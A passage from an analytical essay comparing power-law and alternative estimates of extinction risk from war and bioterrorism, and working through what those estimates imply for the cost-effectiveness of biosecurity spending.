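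The formula barely changes tolls far below the population limit. It turns 73 million deaths into 73.4 million, but five billion into about 8.5 billion. With an exponent of 0.67, roughly what Cirillo and Taleb find for conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, this lowers the probability of more than five billion deaths by only about 30%. The population limit is therefore a weak objection to Model 3 unless something else makes the distribution depart from the power law at much lower tolls. The stretching formula is itself a choice, and no conflict in the record killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time, so there are no data to test it near the limit.

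Cirillo and Taleb use the method to argue that the historical record understates the danger of war. They scale past death tolls up to today's population, and the conflicts above their threshold of 145,000 deaths then average about 18 million deaths. The fitted curve implies an average of 37 million, because it allows for conflicts worse than any that have happened so far.

### How large wars could get

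For wars, the choice of exponent makes less difference because the curve spans a smaller range. *How bad could a war get*, by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, reviews six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths. The exponents range from 0.35 to 0.74, with an average of 0.60, so Cederman's 0.41 is towards the low end. With a lower cutoff of 1,000 deaths, this range gives yearly extinction risks from about 2 × 10^-5 down to 6 × 10^-8. The average exponent gives 4.8 × 10^-7, almost exactly the figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie published, because the effects of their low exponent and missing cutoff happen to cancel out.

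The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made one of the higher estimates. According to Clare and Martin, the parameters in his book *Only the Dead* imply that one war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and that 3 in 10,000 would kill eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the chance of a war that kills everyone by 2100 is about 1.2%. This estimate covers wars fought with any weapons, whereas Model 3 attributes only a tenth of enormous wars to bioweapons.

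Clare and Martin doubt that the data can support such a precise conclusion. Only two of the works they reviewed compared the power law with other curves, and both found that the alternatives also fit. There are also reasons to think the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue after it had killed 90% of the population. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argue that public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more people, and that enormous wars may become too complex to manage. Clare and Martin find neither of the political scientists' explanations fully convincing. They think technology probably limited the size of wars in the nineteenth century, but see no strong reason to think modern weapons impose a limit short of extinction.

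### Grilo's far lower estimates

Vasco Grilo has taken the idea of a bending tail much further. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo calculated the share of the world population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, and fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years. The median yearly extinction risk across the 100 best fits is 6.36 × 10^-14. A plain power law fitted to the same years gives 0.0122%, about two billion times higher. In a comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Grilo estimates the yearly extinction risk from terrorist attacks at 4.35 × 10^-15, about 300 million times lower than Model 3's estimate.

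Grilo argues that a power law must fail eventually, because it makes a war with 800 million deaths as likely to grow to eight billion as a war with eight billion deaths is to grow to 80 billion, and 80 billion deaths are impossible. Grilo also criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie's guess that a tenth of the largest attacks would lead to extinction. Grilo suggests that people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% for things they don't understand, although the true figure could be many orders of magnitude lower.

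The choice of curve almost entirely determines Grilo's result. Among 102 distributions that fit about equally well by Grilo's measure, the yearly risk ranges from zero to 15.7%. The highest figure is absurd, since humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the two centuries in the data. Aaron Clauset, who led the terrorism studies, thinks such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". He told Grilo that this measure of fit is a poor guide for heavy-tailed data. He also warned that the few largest events are the noisiest, so a true power law will often appear to bend downwards.

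The worst tenth of the years is also a very small sample of about 20 years, 12 of them from the two world wars. Replying to *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare pointed out that the years of a major war are not independent observations, because each depends on the year before. Grilo answered that a power law gives nearly the same risk whether one counts years or whole wars. This suggests that the power-law estimate is robust to that choice, but it doesn't show that the much lower estimates are too.

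Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, shows that the estimated extinction risk depends heavily on the lower cutoff for which years are included. The data cover all conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, including civilians. A power law fitted to roughly the worst half of the years gives a risk of about 0.01% a year. Using only years in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity lowers the estimate to about 0.001%, and using only the 32 worst years lowers it to 8.98 × 10^-12. Grilo trusts the last estimate most because it relies on the data closest to extinction.

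The data for those 32 years have a serious problem. Early records are incomplete, so Grilo scaled up the deaths using rough guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the dataset. For 1630, the adjustment multiplies recorded deaths by nearly 12. The scaling moves the worst years from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War. That war and a guess about missing records may therefore account for much of the steep drop.

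Clare conceded to Grilo that his earlier estimate, just under 1% by 2100, was too high and should have allowed more for other curves. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected. A risk of 6.36 × 10^-14 a year means one extinction in about 15 trillion years, and Clare doubted this could be right in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing bioweapons research.

Even if the plain power law has only a 1% chance of being correct and the risk is otherwise zero, the yearly risk is 1.2 × 10^-6, about 20 million times Grilo's figure. An overall risk as low as Grilo's would require odds of about two billion to one against the power law, and 20 years of data can't justify that confidence. Grilo replied that a model deserves less weight when its predictions are implausible, and that one outlier among dozens of models shouldn't dominate the average. That is a fair reason to give the power law less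 weight, but not to ignore it, as the median largely does. Grilo also describes the figure as a starting point based on past deaths, to be adjusted for other evidence, and accepts that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The other main objection is that past wars are the wrong reference class. Clare argued that globalisation and new weapons made the Second World War possible, and that the range of possible wars has probably shifted again since then. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues more broadly in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require extremely improbable or unprecedented events, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. One commenter compared Grilo's method to estimating the danger from asteroids by counting the people they had killed in the past 200 years. Grilo answered that war data are much more informative, because the worst year of war was only about two and a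 half orders of magnitude short of extinction, while asteroid deaths were at least seven short. By that standard, data on bioterrorism are even less informative than data on asteroids, because the deadliest attack was nine orders of magnitude short.

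## What a lower or unknown risk does to the case for spending

Estimates of extinction risk can differ by a factor of thousands and still lead to the same spending decision, because the decision also depends on how many lives are at stake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether a biosecurity budget does more good by preventing extinction or by preventing smaller attacks.

### The price of a life-year

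They compare the options by cost per life-year, which is the money spent divided by the expected number of years of life saved:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of protection, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the money removes.

C is $250 billion, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rough estimate of the cost of a century of better health systems worldwide. The World Bank had estimated that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimal international standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that this would also prevent a fifth of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks. For extinction they set R at only 1%, because anyone trying to end humanity would probably design a disease to overcome medical defences. L is 10^16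 life-years, or a population of ten billion lasting about a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

With Model 3's war estimate of 5 × 10^-5 per century, the formula gives

$250 billion / (5 × 10^-5 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $50.

The terrorism estimate gives a cost of $18 per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect about one biological attack per century to kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, and they count 50 years of life lost per death. Protection against such attacks costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, and protection against smaller ones costs even more. Preventing extinction therefore looks at least 5,000 times cheaper per life-year.

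The comparison omits death tolls between 100,000 and extinction, where Model 3's terrorism curve puts most of the expected deaths. One attack a year with an average of 140,000 deaths comes to 14 million per century. Preventing a fifth of those deaths would cost about $1,800 per life-year, even if extinction were impossible. Health systems would probably be less effective against the largest attacks, but anyone who trusts the curve should think ordinary biosecurity is much more cost-effective than the $250,000 figure suggests.

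Governments answer mainly to people alive now, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat the calculation, discounting future costs and benefits. Model 3 then gives a cost of $110,000 to $310,000 per life-year at a 1% discount rate, and $190,000 to $500,000 at 5%. Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 per life-year reasonable for healthcare, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that healthcare would be the better use of money.

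That concession depends partly on their war calculation lacking a lower cutoff. Restoring a cutoff of 1,000 deaths brings the discounted war figure below $30,000 at either rate, although also using the average war exponent of 0.60 raises it back above $100,000. They also say that the short-term case needs a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, but their own results imply a threshold of only about 2 in a million. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century, converted to a yearly risk, is more than a hundred times that threshold, while the published Model 3 estimate falls just below it.

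### How far Model 3 would have to fall

If future generations count in full, extinction prevention remains cheaper than the cheapest ordinary biosecurity until the estimated extinction risk falls to one in 100 million per century. That is 1/5,000 of the war estimate and 1/14,000 of the terrorism estimate. The $250 billion doesn't affect this ranking because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

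Counting only fatal bioterror attacks lowers the terrorism estimate about fortyfold. This raises the cost per life-year from $18 to about $750, which does not change the ranking. A higher exponent can raise the cost much more. The ranking reverses for terrorism once the exponent exceeds about 0.93, just over two standard errors above the 0.5 that Model 3 uses. With the exponent of about 1.4 found for terrorism in general, the cost is more than $9 billion per life-year.

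None of this affects the war estimate, which has its own data and exponent. Even the steepest war exponent in Clare and Martin's review, 0.74, gives a cost of about $450 per life-year once the cutoff is restored. The ranking for war reverses only if the curve bends sharply in the tail, as Grilo's curves do. Grilo's median estimate for war implies a cost of nearly $400 million per life-year, though it covers wars fought with any weapon. So the choice between preventing extinction and preventing smaller attacks depends mostly on how the largest wars are distributed, and the bioterrorism record provides no evidence about that.

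### Other threats to the same future

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separately objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignore background risk, the existential risk from all other sources. This objection would apply even if Model 3's probabilities were correct, because preventing a biological catastrophe secures a million-year future only if nothing else cuts that future short.

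Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If every century carries the same existential risk r, humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected number of future life-years is then

L = 10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + …] ≈ 10^12 × (1 − r) / r

Thorstad assumes an existential risk of 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of about one in six for all existential risks together. The expected number of future life-years is then 4 × 10^12, which is 1/2,500 of the number Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, and the cost per life-year in the war estimate rises from $50 to $125,000. Thorstad gets $100,000 because he also counts the century in which the catastrophe is prevented. His terrorism figure is about $35,000. If the same money reduced biological risk by 1% in every future century, the costs would be $7,100 for terrorism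 and $20,000 for war, but $250 billion pays for only one century of protection.

| Assumption | Terrorism, cost per life-year | War, cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $18 | $50 |
| Only fatal bioterror attacks counted | $750 | $50 |
| Terrorism exponent of 1.4 | More than $9 billion | $50 |
| War cutoff of 1,000 deaths | $18 | $3 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $190,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% background risk per century | $35,000 | $100,000 |
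| 20% background risk, only fatal bioterror attacks counted | $1.5 million | $100,000 |

Accounting for background risk alone leaves extinction prevention only slightly more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity. The fortyfold correction wouldn't change the ranking by itself, but combined with background risk it makes ordinary biosecurity the better value for terrorism. Thorstad also compares the results with the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. The published cost per life-year for war would only have to double before the money did more good at those charities.

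Oddly, pessimism about other risks therefore weakens the case for reducing the risk from bioweapons. People who think humanity is in great danger now can avoid this conclusion by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad doubts. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high today but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

In his reply to Thorstad, Ord defended the million-year future as a reasonable expectation and said it was more contentious to assume that risk stays high permanently. He noted that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in total. But Ord acknowledged that most of the expected value then comes from a small chance of an extremely long future, and that there may be reasons not to compare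 such prospects by their averages. The case for spending would then depend on two unlikely extremes, a very large attack and a very long future.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) likewise argues that a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk is enough to make preventing extinction very valuable, and suggests that advanced AI might lower risk that far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before then. Together, these probabilities reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 people.

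In the 2017 calculation, cutting the risk by a factor of 100 raises the war figure to $5,000, which is still far cheaper than ordinary biosecurity but fifty times the cost of global health. Bentham's Bulldog avoids the problem by assuming a far larger future population. With 10^52 people at stake, even Grilo's tiny probabilities would justify the spending, and the dispute over power laws would hardly matter. The commenter mhendric objected that the argument now needs several extra assumptions, including a technology that removes nearly all other risks, and that many people and funders would find it much less attractive.

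Population decline could also shrink the future without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which low birth rates leave at most 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. Even if each lived for 100 years, that would be no more than 3 × 10^12 life-years, fewer than we would expect with a 20% risk of extinction per century. Thorstad accepts that such long projections are uncertain. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a 1% chance of a much larger population would outweigh them.

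### Acting on a badly supported probability

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, turns this kind of reply into a general rule. If one credible model implies enormous stakes, giving it even 1% credence makes the expected stakes high whatever the other models imply, unless another possibility with equally high stakes points the opposite way. Chappell draws on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite to support their point that uncertainty about a very low estimate is not reassuring.

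Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that the 1% needs an argument. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Countless such futures are incompatible with each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis claim that risk is now 10% to 20% per century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give all three claims together a probability near 1%.

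Chappell replied that the 1% was an illustration of how expected value works. He thought Thorstad's earlier argument needed the time of perils hypothesis to have a negligible probability, but that Thorstad had argued as if it were enough for the hypothesis to be probably false. Chappell also denied that either side's starting assumptions should count as the default. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought the carols were a poor comparison because people generally want humanity to survive and will work to keep the risk low, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols.

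Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle a question about expected value. But Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a small probability reduces the advantage in cost-effectiveness, and Model 3's figures support him. If there is a 1% chance that the published war estimate is correct, and otherwise no risk, the cost per life-year rises from $50 to $5,000, which is still far below that of ordinary biosecurity. If there is also only a 1% chance of a million-year future, the cost rises to about $500,000, twice that of the cheapest ordinary measures. With the same two discounts, the terrorism estimate gives a cost of about $180,000, slightly less than those measures. With just one of these discounts, both estimates already imply a higher cost per life-year than global health spending.

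Errors in estimates can also make a risk look too large. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates someone who estimates the probabilities of 100 threats and ranks them. The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 1, and about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The top-ranked threat is usually there because its probability was greatly overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The median overestimate for that threat is about 60,000-fold, or roughly 1,000-fold if the list has only ten threats.

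These figures depend heavily on the simulation's settings. The commenter dan.pandori objected that the true risks in the simulation differ far less than the errors, which practically guarantees the result. When titotal reran it with more varied risks and smaller errors, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. titotal chose a power law because many natural hazards follow one, but admits this is not a very strong argument for using it to compare different threats.

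An overestimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. As the commenter MaxReith pointed out, picking the highest estimate is still the best strategy in titotal's basic simulation. That can change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. titotal also simulated 50 well-studied threats and 50 speculative ones, which differed only in that the speculative estimates had larger errors. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous.

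Millett and Snyder-Beattie's comparison has a similar imbalance, because the figures for ordinary attacks come from recorded events and the figure for extinction is extrapolated. This is a reason to discount the 5,000-fold advantage somewhat. But they compared only a few options, so titotal's correction factors don't apply. Selection is a bigger worry for Ord's 1 in 30, because it comes from a list of estimated threats in which engineered pandemics rank near the top. Model 3 is neither the highest nor the lowest estimate of biological extinction risk, so neither Chappell's rule nor the optimizer's curse gives a clear reason to raise or lower it.

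### Spending that needs no extinction estimate

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They list power-law extrapolation and near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis as possible guides to the risk of events that kill at least five billion people, but they take their numbers mainly from published estimates, especially Ord's.

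In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They expect this to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They estimate the benefit to Americans alone at $646 billion or more, using the value that American regulators place on preventing a death and a discount rate of 7%.

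As published, Model 3 implies about a 0.02% chance per decade of a bioweapons attack or war with more than five billion deaths, so eliminating that danger completely would achieve only a fifth of the promised reduction. Most of the reduction would have to come from the other two risks, unless biological risk is much higher than Model 3 implies, as Ord estimates.

Shulman and Thornley also advise against counting all the future generations a project might save when applying governments' usual cost limits. A government that funded every project that passed this test would spend more than most voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley's case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on the value of future generations. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth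 $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. This would be true even if Model 3's estimate were a million times too high.
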